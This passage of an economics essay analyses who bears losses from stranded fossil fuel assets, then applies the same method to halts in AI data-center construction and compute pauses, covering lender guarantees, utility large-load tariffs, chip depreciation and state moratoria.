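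Most of this was a transfer between countries. Fuel importers such as China and the European Union gained, exporters such as Russia, Canada and the United States lost, and world output changed by less than 1 percent. The United States did worse if it kept promoting fossil fuels, because cheap oil from the Middle East would still undercut its producers.

Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2022) used data on 43,439 oil and gas production sites to estimate which people and governments would bear the loss. They assumed that investors had expected policies leading to 3.5°C of warming, then realized in 2022 that the European Union and East Asian countries would meet their net-zero emissions pledges. Expected profits over the next 15 years fell by $1.4 trillion, at a discount rate of 6 percent. This estimate is lower than Mercure and colleagues' highest figure partly because it leaves out coal and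 assumes weaker climate policy.

The team then followed the loss through a network of 1.8 million companies. The table shows how much of the loss fell on members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at each stage.

| Where the study counts the loss | Share in OECD countries |
|---|---|
| Countries where the oil and gas fields are | 39.2% |
| Countries where the oil and gas companies have their headquarters | 51.7% |
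| Countries of the companies and funds that own them | 57.1% |
| Countries of the governments and individuals who ultimately own everything | 55.5% |

Britain's loss was nine times as large when measured by company headquarters as by the location of the fields. Governments ultimately bore $484 billion, or 34 percent of the total, mostly outside the OECD, where many oil companies are state-owned. Individuals bore more than half, partly through pension funds. In the United States, the richest tenth of households held about 82 percent of the country's loss, but their share came to only 0.4 percent of their wealth.

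For 239 companies, the loss exceeded shareholders' equity, by a combined $129 billion. If lenders absorbed that whole shortfall, they would recover about 64 cents on the dollar of the $361 billion these companies owed. The $1.4 trillion excludes income lost by workers and suppliers, which was on average four times the lost profits.

### Do share prices already reflect the risk?

Leaton and colleagues argued in 2013 that investors were not systematically taking unburnable carbon into account. Analysts assumed in their models that companies would sell their reserves and use the money to find more. Leaton and colleagues cited an estimate by the bank HSBC that strict climate policy could reduce the value of fossil fuel companies' shares by 40 to 60 percent.

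Skeptics reply that companies would produce much of the threatened fuel decades from now, so it adds little to today's share prices. Suppose a company has enough reserves for 40 years and earns the same profit every year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the second half of its reserves makes up only 13 percent of its value. But this calculation assumes that fuel prices hold up until the ban. If demand weakens or rivals sell their reserves early, prices fall much sooner, and the company earns less on the fuel it is producing now.

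Investors may also have good reason to doubt that governments will keep their promises. If investors think a policy that would halve a company's value has a 10 percent chance of happening, the company's shares should be only 5 percent cheaper. Under pressure from activist shareholders, ExxonMobil agreed to publish a report on the risk of stranded assets, according to Trellis' *Exxon, stranded assets and the new math*. In the 2014 report, the company said that none of its reserves would become stranded, because it too thought limits strict enough to strand them were highly unlikely.

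Share prices suggest that investors noticed the risk but considered it small or distant. In April 2009, scientists published research indicating that about three-quarters of fossil fuel reserves had to stay unused, and shares in the largest American oil and gas companies fell by an average of 1.5 to 2 percent. Hundreds of news stories about unburnable carbon in 2012 and 2013 had little further effect.

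Investors also seem to distinguish between developed and undeveloped reserves. *Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves and Firm Value* (Atanasova and Schwartz, 2019) found that investors valued oil that companies could extract from existing wells, but that growth in undeveloped reserves reduced a company's value. Undeveloped reserves take longer to produce and need heavy investment first. The effect was stronger in countries with strict climate policies, which makes policy risk a more likely explanation, though investors might also dislike the spending for reasons unrelated to climate.

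Since 2021, events have mostly favored people who kept their oil shares. Oil companies made record profits in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the Iran conflict raised prices again in 2026. ExxonMobil's share price had risen 40% for the year by early September (Moadel, *ExxonMobil Is Up 40% in 2026*, 2026). Reuters' *Cash-rich oil majors face post-Iran strategy rethink* (2026) attributes the industry's high profits partly to record refining margins.

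These gains show that the owners of fuel can do well even when less of it is burned. The Global Carbon Project expects oil emissions to fall 1.9 percent in 2026, the same year ExxonMobil's shares rose so much. Wars caused much of the increase, so it doesn't show that investors were right about climate policy. When supply is short, the remaining producers can charge more, just as China's mining ban raised the income of miners elsewhere. A climate policy that restricts drilling could therefore enrich the owners of wells that stay open, while one that reduces demand would hurt nearly all producers.

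### Opposition and the expectation of a rescue

Owners who expect to lose money from a policy have a reason to fight it, which makes the policy less likely. The German government proposed a levy on emissions aimed at lignite, a highly polluting type of coal. Lobby groups and politicians from the governing coalition objected, as von Schickfus describes, and the government replaced the levy with a plan that paid companies for not running their plants.

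Sen and von Schickfus (2017) studied how the value of energy utilities responded as this proposal developed. They concluded that investors cared about stranded assets but expected the government to compensate them. Expected compensation makes share prices harder to interpret. Suppose again that a policy would halve a company's value. Its shares should be 3 percent cheaper if investors see a 6 percent chance of the policy and expect no compensation, or if they see a 30 percent chance and expect the government to cover 80 percent of the loss.

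Expecting a bailout can also increase the eventual loss. Semieniuk and colleagues warn that investors who count on one may keep financing new wells, which would leave more owners to compensate and more people with a reason to lobby. A bailout is plausible because covering the entire loss in the study's main scenario would cost most rich countries no more than 1 to 2 percent of a year's output.

It is unclear how often this blocks a policy. In the German case, lobbying changed who paid, but the government still planned to cut the plants' output. A survey of four leading environmental economics journals, summarized by the Berlin School of Economics, found that much research on climate policy ignored stranded assets. Countries that import fuel also have an interest in such policies going ahead, though their gains are spread across many more people.

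### The green paradox

Owners who expect a limit may also rush to sell their fuel before it arrives, which would raise emissions in the meantime. Economists call this the green paradox, which Hans-Werner Sinn analyzed in 2008.

Suppose an owner can make a profit of $40 on a barrel of oil today. At 5 percent interest, that $40 would grow to $65 in ten years, so leaving the oil in the ground pays only if the owner expects to make more than $65 on it then. If a future limit on emissions reduces the expected profit from $70 to $50, the owner should sell now.

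The evidence for such a rush is fairly weak. Both ownership studies include scenarios in which low-cost producers raise their share of sales, but the researchers assumed this behavior rather than predicting it. Mercure and colleagues note that producers' output had until recently stayed constant relative to their reserves. They suggest that low fuel prices might reflect an intention to sell out, but prices can be low for many other reasons.

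An expected limit also discourages new drilling, because a well that takes years to repay its cost is a bad investment if it may have to close early. Atanasova and Schwartz's results are consistent with this. A rush to sell before the limit takes effect therefore seems most likely where owners already have spare capacity and low costs, as in parts of the Middle East. Long notice, which helped the Dutch government defend its coal law in court, would give these owners more time to sell.

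### The method in four steps

The same method can estimate the cost of halting other industries. It starts with a list of the assets and the profit each one should earn. The next step is to choose a halt scenario, which specifies what stops, when it stops and what the owners can still do with their property. The loss on each asset is then the present value of the profit it would no longer earn:

Loss = sum over all years t of (expected profit − profit under the halt) / (1 + r)^t

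Here r is the discount rate, and the profit under the halt includes any salvage value. The last step is to trace the loss to the people who bear it.

Suppose a company expects its only plant to earn $100 million a year for ten years. A halt closes the plant after three years, and the company sells the equipment for $100 million. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the loss is $334 million. At 4 percent, it is $445 million, so analysts should show how much their results depend on the rate. In the 8 percent case, if shareholders have $250 million in equity, they lose all of it and lenders bear the other $84 million. A pension fund that owns 40 percent of the shares loses $100 million.

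An estimate is only as reliable as the scenario it is based on. Semieniuk and colleagues' figure of $1.4 trillion is what investors would lose if their expectations changed in a particular way, and it does not include the probability of that change. The possible loss can also move to a new owner when an oil company sells its riskiest fields, and regulators may find the buyer harder to monitor.

The method also mainly traces losses through share ownership, while many of the losses on power plants moved through contracts and regulated prices. If the plant's customers had guaranteed its debt, they would owe the $84 million, but a map of shareholders would not include them. An analyst therefore has to read the loan guarantees, purchase contracts and utility rules as well as the list of owners.

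## Who would bear the loss if AI data-center construction stopped?

If construction of AI data centers had stopped in late 2026, the shareholders and lenders behind unfinished sites would have lost first, because many of the guarantees that protect lenders take effect only once a building is in use. Electricity customers could also have had to pay for power plants and lines that utilities had built for sites that never opened.

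The size of the loss would depend on whether AI companies could keep using the data centers they already had. When China banned cryptocurrency mining, miners elsewhere earned more, and owners of finished data centers might likewise charge higher rents if nobody could build new ones. Losses would be much larger if AI companies also stopped paying for finished sites because demand collapsed or a government ordered them to switch off their machines.

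The table separates these two situations. Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies that build and run data centers on their own balance sheets. Neoclouds are smaller companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out.

| Who holds the loss | If only construction stops | If AI companies also stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' shareholders | Unfinished sites and orders they cannot cancel | Finished sites, guarantees and stakes in AI companies |
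| Landlords that develop sites | Their own money in unfinished buildings | Rent on finished buildings |
| Lenders to single-site companies | Loans on buildings that earn no rent yet | Loans on finished buildings, unless a guarantor pays |
| Neoclouds' bondholders | Probably little, unless the neocloud needs new sites to repay them | Most of their money, if chip prices fall |
| Chipmakers | Lost orders, and supplies they have already committed to buy | Guarantees of their customers' debts |
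| Insurers | Claims on delayed projects and losses on loans they hold | Losses on more of those loans |
| Utilities and their other customers | Plants and lines built for sites that never open | Plants and lines that served sites now closed |

### How much the companies have promised

In November 2026, the Bank of England put hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That figure includes debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX and Google's parent, Alphabet. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, notes that it is not an estimate of losses. The companies have not yet spent much of this money, and they might be able to cancel some of the commitments after a halt.

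Borrowing has grown quickly. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8 percent of all bonds sold by companies with investment-grade ratings.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Google's relationship with Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is an example of this circularity. Google owns part of Anthropic, supplies its chips and guarantees some of its rent. The Decoder cites a report that Anthropic has promised to spend about $200 billion on Google's cloud services over five years, more than 40 percent of the future cloud revenue customers have committed to Google. If Anthropic failed, Google's shareholders would lose in all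 of these ways at once, and the data centers Google had built to earn the $200 billion might become stranded assets.

### Who guarantees the chips

Lenders have agreed to provide $34.5 billion for Anthropic's use of Google's AI chips (TPUs). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that a company created for the deal borrows the money, buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Senior lenders provide $30 billion and junior lenders $4.5 billion. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, guarantees only the senior debt, reportedly up to $29 billion.

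Suppose Anthropic stops paying as soon as all the racks are in place, and the racks then sell for $15 billion. The senior lenders receive that $15 billion, and Broadcom pays them the other $15 billion they are owed. The junior lenders receive nothing. Ignoring interest, the senior lenders lose money only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion, and the junior lenders recover something only if the racks sell for more than $30 billion. Junior lenders earn 8.5 percent for taking this risk, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the senior debt.

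An early halt would limit losses because the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Loans for buildings offer less of this protection. For example, five data-center projects for Anthropic raised about $15.2 billion before construction began.

### What Google guarantees in Kentucky

TeraWulf, which began as a Bitcoin miner, is building three data centers for Anthropic on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky. Anthropic has signed 20-year leases worth about $19 billion, or $950 million a year on average. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) reports that TeraWulf plans to finance construction with about $5 billion of bonds and $1 billion of its own money.

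Google agreed in November 2026 to guarantee the rent, but its guarantee for each building starts only after Anthropic begins paying rent on the last hall in that building. Moadel (2026) points out in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* that this leaves the construction risk with TeraWulf and its lenders. TeraWulf expects to deliver the buildings between late 2027 and mid-2028.

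Suppose construction stops after TeraWulf has spent the full $6 billion but before it has finished any of the buildings. If the site and its power connection sell for $2 billion, TeraWulf loses the $1 billion it invested, and the bondholders lose $3 billion of the $5 billion they lent. Google owes nothing under the guarantee.

If Anthropic stops paying after the guarantee has started, Google can pay the rent due and take over as tenant. Under certain conditions, it can instead pay an agreed termination fee and gain the right to own the TeraWulf subsidiary that leases out the buildings, according to 凤凰网's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026).

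Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, reports that Google must keep a lease during the first six years if the building can still supply its TPUs with at least 50 percent of the electricity set aside for Anthropic. Because this condition concerns available power, a fall in demand for AI would not release Google, but a government order to disconnect the building might.

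If Google took over all three leases with 19 years left, the remaining rent would total about $18 billion, with a present value of $9.1 billion at an 8 percent discount rate. But Google would get 401 megawatts of computing capacity for that rent, so its loss would be the difference between the rent and what the capacity was worth to it. Anthropic and TeraWulf also pay Google for the guarantee.

Google's guarantee may not last long, because it ends once Anthropic's credit rating has stayed comfortably within investment grade for three months. TeraWulf expects that to happen in 2028, the year it plans to finish the campus. After that, the bondholders would depend on Anthropic alone. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, so it could probably survive a short slump. However, a good rating in 2028 would not protect lenders from a halt in 2032. The bonds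 for WPPSS plants 4 and 5 were also rated investment grade, but the guarantee behind them failed, though for a legal reason that nobody has raised about Google's.

Google has negotiated different terms elsewhere. It received warrants for about 14 percent of TeraWulf in return for supporting the company's Lake Mariner site in New York State. Quartz (2026) reports that Google's guarantee at a site in Texas also covers contracts to buy electricity from a gas plant being built there for the data centers, and that Google is expected to receive about 20 percent of the project.

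### How a data center's power plant reaches other customers' bills

Most data centers buy at least some of their power through the local grid, and utilities often have to expand it before they know how much power a new data center will use. Suppose a utility spends $1.25 billion on a gas plant and $450 million on lines and substations to serve a 500-megawatt data center. If the utility earns an 8.8 percent return and spreads the cost over forty years, it needs to collect $192 million in the first full year, before taxes and running costs.

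While the data center runs, its payments can cover the $192 million. If it closes and nobody else needs the capacity, the utility can ask the regulator to include the cost in everyone's rates. Shared equally among one million customers, the cost would add $16 a month to each bill.

The regulator could refuse to let the utility recover the cost from customers, at least for a gas plant that was no longer used and useful. But the utility would have a good argument that the spending was prudent, and a power line that still carried a little electricity would be harder to exclude from rates than an abandoned reactor.

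Other customers may be able to use some of the grid capacity set aside for data centers. In parts of West London, where data centers helped exhaust the local grid's capacity, electricity companies warned some housing developers that they might wait until 2037 for a connection, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. If data centers there gave up their reserved capacity, those homes could use it. Other customers are much less likely to need a power line to a remote rural site.

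Bills can also rise when data centers stay and pay their share. A Virginia legislative study found in 2024 that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them under existing rates. But it estimated that the new plants and lines needed for future demand, along with higher energy prices, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill from Dominion, the state's largest utility. If data centers then stopped growing, customers would still owe money for the plants already built, though Virginia could avoid building more.

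### What a large-load tariff requires

A large-load tariff is a set of terms for very large electricity customers, designed to make them pay for what a utility builds for them even if they later use less power or leave. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved such a tariff for data centers served by AEP Ohio, whose territory includes the fast-growing data-center market around Columbus. Its main terms are as follows:

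| Clause | What the customer must do |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Follow these terms if it is a new data center of more than 25 megawatts |
| Minimum payment | Pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less |
| Term | Keep paying for up to 12 years, including up to four years of gradual growth |
| Financial security | Prove that it can afford these obligations |
| Exit fee | Pay a fee if it cancels the project or cannot meet its contract |

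Similar tariffs often require companies with weak credit to post collateral, such as cash or a bank's promise to pay. AEP Ohio does not own power plants, so the minimum payment it charges covers the use of its lines, not the cost of generating electricity.

Suppose the 500-megawatt data center signs a 12-year contract, reserves its full capacity from the first day, and is charged $10 per kilowatt a month to use the lines. It must pay for at least 425 megawatts, which comes to $4.25 million a month, or $51 million a year. If it leaves after three years, it will have paid at least $153 million, and the minimum payments for the remaining nine years would total $459 million.

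By then the utility has recovered only three of the forty annual installments on its $450 million of lines, and $416 million is outstanding. How much of that falls on other customers depends on how the exit fee is calculated:

| Exit fee | What the departing customer owes | Line costs left for others |
|---|---|---|
| All nine years, paid at once | $459 million | $0 |
| All nine years, paid annually | $459 million, worth $308 million on the day it leaves | $108 million |
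| Three years' payments, paid at once | $153 million | $263 million |
| No fee | $0 | $416 million |

These figures assume that nobody else uses the lines and that the customer can pay. If the data center belongs to a single-site company that has no other assets and has posted collateral worth two years of minimum payments, the utility can count on only $102 million. It would have to claim the rest in bankruptcy alongside other creditors. The collateral matters most in a general halt, because many data centers could fail at once.

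The tariff seems to discourage speculative requests. After Ohio approved it, the total demand from data-center projects waiting to connect to AEP Ohio's network fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project, so a utility that builds for every request it receives will build too much even if AI keeps growing.

### Where the tariffs leave gaps

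Even a customer that completes its contract can leave much of a line's cost unrecovered. After 12 years, 70 percent of the original cost of a line with a forty-year life is still outstanding, or $315 million in the example. A longer contract would reduce this amount, but few AI companies would commit for forty years.

Power plants are a bigger problem because they cost more. In November 2025, Virginia's regulator approved terms that require Dominion's largest new customers to sign 14-year contracts. These customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the line capacity they reserve and at least 60 percent of the generating capacity. In the example, the gas plant costs $141 million in its first year, and a customer that used no power would still pay about $85 million. The utility would have to recover the rest, more than $55 million, from others or absorb it.

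In Ohio, separate companies own the power plants and sell into a regional market run by PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states. Their investors would bear much of the loss on unneeded plants. But PJM buys generating capacity in advance, based on demand forecasts, and customers pay for it even if the expected data centers never open. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion, or 63 percent, of the capacity cost for the year beginning in June 2025 to existing and expected data centers. A utility's exit fee covers its own lines and would not return that money to customers.

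Some large customers negotiate private contracts instead of using a published tariff. Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School argued in 2025 that the secrecy of these contracts makes it hard for the public to tell whether other customers are subsidizing the large ones. New tariffs generally leave older contracts unchanged, so the terms a regulator approves today may not cover data centers already under construction.

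Making developers supply their own power avoids some of these problems. Ireland, where data centers used 22 percent of all electricity in 2024, now requires new ones to provide enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand from the grid. If such a data center closed, its owners and lenders would bear the loss on the generators. Google's guarantee in Texas similarly makes Google, rather than the local utility's customers, responsible for the gas plant's contracts. This approach costs more because each site must pay for equipment that several customers on a grid could have shared.

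### What happened as credit tightened in 2026

In October 2025 investors competed to lend to AI data-center projects. Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reports that TeraWulf's first bond sale with Google's support attracted more than $10 billion of orders for $3.2 billion of bonds. A year later, interest rates were high and investors were more selective. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) reports that 47 large data-center projects had fallen through in 2026 by late October, partly because of financing and partly because of local opposition.

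The change hurt shareholders before it hurt lenders. Shares of CoreWeave, a neocloud, fell by more than 27 percent in the month to October 22. In April TeraWulf had sold about $1 billion of new shares at $19 each to pay for construction and other costs. On November 4, the day it announced Google's guarantee, its shares closed at $11.70, so April buyers who still held them had lost 38 percent. By that afternoon, shares of Cipher Digital, another former miner, were down 18 percent for the day. Texas's governor-elect had promised a moratorium on data centers, and Cipher's planned sites are all in Texas. As with fossil fuels, the threat of a halt alone may have reduced the value of the companies exposed to it.

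Lenders mostly responded by asking for more interest and better guarantees on new loans. The $5 billion bond sale that TeraWulf was preparing in early December will show how much they now want. Its first bonds paid 7.75 percent despite Google's support, and Epoch AI attributes that rate partly to the risk of construction delays. Lenders who have already paid for half-finished buildings are the most exposed to a sudden halt. Some projects also depend on linked loans, insurance policies and payments triggered by construction milestones. Hoffman (2026) warns in *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* that if one part fails, both the insurers and the financial backers can lose money.

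These cancellations are only a partial guide to a general halt. A developer that cancels a project before construction loses what it spent on design, permits and deposits, but it can often sell the land to someone who still wants to build. In a general halt there would be few such buyers, and some projects would be nearly finished.

Utilities risk overbuilding even without a government pause. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein consider only about 35 percent of planned data centers feasible, according to Christian. If they are right, a utility that prepared for every plan would build nearly three times the capacity it needed.

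## How well do these precedents fit a pause on AI compute?

Compute means the chips used to train and run AI models and the data centers that house them. A "pause" on compute can mean, for example, that a company waits some weeks before training or using its next model, that a regulator limits how much compute goes into training, or that a state stops issuing permits for data centers. Of these, only the permit ban would stop construction, as the cancellations of the reactors and the Super Collider did.

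| Measure | What stops | What owners can still do | What could be stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Training or using one stronger model | Serve customers and do research with existing models | Very little |
| Training limit | Some or all large training runs | Serve customers with existing models | Chips that cannot find other work |
| Construction moratorium | New data centers | Run finished data centers | Planned sites, and half-built ones if the rule covers them |

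### Waiting before the next model

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legally requiring a company that trains a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

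Neither step leaves many chips idle. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing during the training delay. During a waiting period, researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker, as Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

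Because the work continues, these measures cost little but also achieve little. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect.

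Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), so investors did not seem alarmed. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but SCANA's and LILCO's shareholders had far more reason to worry.

The larger risk for Anthropic is losing customers to its rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The power-plant precedents don't help estimate this risk, because a utility with a local monopoly does not lose its customers when a reactor is late. A rule that applied to every American company would remove most of the risk, but competition from abroad would remain.

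### Limiting training while serving customers

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter measure. AI companies would publish audited figures on how they use their compute, then move much of it away from research that makes models more capable. Their example uses invented but specific shares:

| Use of a company's compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
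| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The idle share stays the same because it consists of spare machines, machines under repair and racks not yet in use. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (the very fast progress that might follow once AI automates AI research) by a year.

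In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI and had passed none of them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. This discussion draft would let a federal testing center limit how fast models' capabilities grow or how many resources companies put into developing them, which could include compute. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

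A company that could not release a finished model would be in a position similar to LILCO's at Shoreham. It might lose the whole cost of the training run, but unlike LILCO, it would keep its equipment and could immediately use the chips for something else.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. In that time, however, an owner of chips with a five-year life could recover 30 percent of their cost. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, so those orders could cause larger losses.

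### State and local moratoria

Maine nearly became the first state to stop large data centers. In April 2026 its legislature passed LD 307, which would have barred permits for data centers over 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, and Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

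Governor Mills vetoed Maine's data center moratorium, but in her veto letter, Mills (2026) said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project in the town of Jay. The Energy Mag's *Maine Governor Vetoes Data Center Moratorium, Citing $550M AI Project* (2026) describes the project as a $550 million plan for a former mill. On the day of the veto, she also signed a law excluding data centers from the state's business tax incentives, according to the State of Maine's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

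New York became the first state with a data center moratorium on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order temporarily halting new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, not all of them data centers, were then seeking grid connections in the state. The legislature had passed a bill in June to halt permits for one year, as French (2026) reported in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*. In early December, a bill with strict new rules for data centers was on its way to Hochul, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*.

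Most other restrictions are local, such as the two-year moratorium a Maryland county adopted in July, but national politicians have taken up the idea too. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has introduced a moratorium bill, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for a moratorium in November, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026) reports that leading House Democrats did the same days later.

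Such a rule would cost more if it stopped work already under way as well as new permits, because developers and lenders have far more to lose on projects they have started. Takings law offers them limited help in either case, since the Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra* that even a 32-month building moratorium was not automatically a taking.

### How quickly do AI chips lose value?

A reactor can run for 60 years, while the lenders financing Anthropic's use of Google's chips are relying on a five-year lease. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work with the same electricity, and they rarely wear out within five years.

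Large companies use similar figures in their accounts. In 2025 Microsoft and Alphabet were spreading the cost of servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five that year, citing the pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years was more realistic, which would mean the companies were overstating their profits.

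Statements from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, support both sides. In March 2025 its chief executive joked that once its new generation was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give" the previous one away. That November its finance chief said that chips it had sold six years earlier were still fully in use. Nvidia had a commercial reason to make both statements, because customers buy new chips more readily if the old ones look obsolete and borrow more easily if lenders think chips last.

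Rental prices have not fallen steadily either. Amazon cut the price of renting some Nvidia-based servers by up to 45 percent in June 2025, then raised the price of some reserved AI servers by about 15 percent in January 2026. An old chip can hold its value while compute is scarce, even when a better one is available. In a general halt, resale prices would probably be much lower than in an ordinary year, as they were for miners' graphics cards.

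### What an idle year costs

Suppose a company owns $30 billion of new chips and spreads their cost evenly over five years (straight-line depreciation). The chips lose $6 billion of book value a year, whether or not anyone uses them. If they sit idle for 90 days, they lose about $1.5 billion of book value while producing nothing. With a three-year life, the loss would be about $2.5 billion.

The company must also pay its lenders and shareholders for the use of their money while the chips are idle. At 8 percent a year, that adds $2.4 billion for a full year, however long the asset lasts. The table compares the chips with two other assets that cost the same:

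| $30 billion asset | Value lost in 90 idle days | Value lost in an idle year | Idle year including financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 5-year life | $1.5 billion | $6.0 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Buildings, 20-year life | $0.4 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Reactors, 60-year life | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.9 billion |

An idle year costs twelve times as much for chips as for reactors when counting only lost book value, and about three times as much when financing is included. These figures exclude the electricity the owner saves. They may understate the loss when demand is strong, because the chips might have earned much more than their depreciation.

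The comparison reverses if the halt is permanent and comes later. After three years of normal use, the owner of the chips has recovered $18 billion and could lose the remaining $12 billion. The owner of the reactors has recovered only $1.5 billion and could lose $28.5 billion. An asset's short life therefore makes a temporary pause relatively expensive, but it reduces the relative cost of a permanent halt.

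A government could use this to reduce the losses by stopping companies from buying new chips but letting them use the ones they had. Owners could then recover most of their money before those chips became useless. If the existing chips were evenly spread in age, capacity would shrink by about a fifth of its original size each year. Germany tried something similar in 2002 when it capped how much more electricity each reactor could produce, but reactors needed decades to use up their allowances.

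### How much other work could the chips do?

A half-built reactor has no second use that is worth much, but most AI chips can both train models and run them for customers. That would greatly reduce the loss from a training limit. A simple formula shows how:

Loss = C × (t / L) × a × (1 − u)

C is what the chips cost, t is the length of the pause, L is the life of the chips, a is the share of them affected, and u is the share of their usual value that they keep in other work. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute in capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent, so a is 45 percent. For $30 billion of chips, the results are as follows:

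| What happens to the chips | Loss in 90 days | Loss in one year |
|---|---|---|
| All of them sit idle | $1.5 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 45 percent sit idle | $0.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 45 percent move to work worth half as much | $0.3 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 45 percent move to work worth 90 percent as much | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |

A single company that moved its chips to serving customers could probably keep most of their value, but if every company did so at once, prices would fall. In Larsen and Dean's example, the compute available to customers grows to 2.7 times its former level. If prices then dropped by 63 percent, the extra chips would bring in no additional revenue. Customers would benefit, as Internet companies did from cheap fiber.

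Whether prices would fall that far depends on how many people want more AI than they can now get or afford. Agents that work for hours on a task use a lot of compute, so cheaper service could lead to much heavier use. But some of the current funding for training comes from investors who expect much better models later. If the limit lasted for years, they might stop investing even if customers were happy with the existing models.

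### Chips that leave the country

China's cryptocurrency miners recovered some of their investment by shipping their machines abroad. AI chips are also portable, and a rack is worth far more than it costs to move, but the buildings, power lines and cooling systems would stay behind.

An American pause would probably restrict such moves. The United States already limits exports of advanced chips, though enforcement is imperfect. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. A strict export ban would increase owners' losses by removing foreign buyers, but a loose one would let the paused work continue elsewhere.

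Companies abroad could also buy new chips that American companies were no longer allowed to install. Chipmakers would then lose fewer orders, and foreign AI companies would gain ground on American ones.

How much Chinese companies would gain from an American pause is disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had already argued in August that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to steal or to learn from by training on their outputs. This seems right as long as Chinese companies are behind, but the effect would shrink as they caught up, so the argument supports a short American pause better than a long one.

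### No captive customers for the chips

Like the fiber companies, owners of AI chips have no captive customers to repay them, so a government loses one of the main ways to buy an owner's consent. New York could promise LILCO decades of payments from customers on Long Island without spending state money. A government that wanted to compensate AI companies would have to use taxes, and voters who want fewer data centers seem unlikely to support paying the companies that built them.

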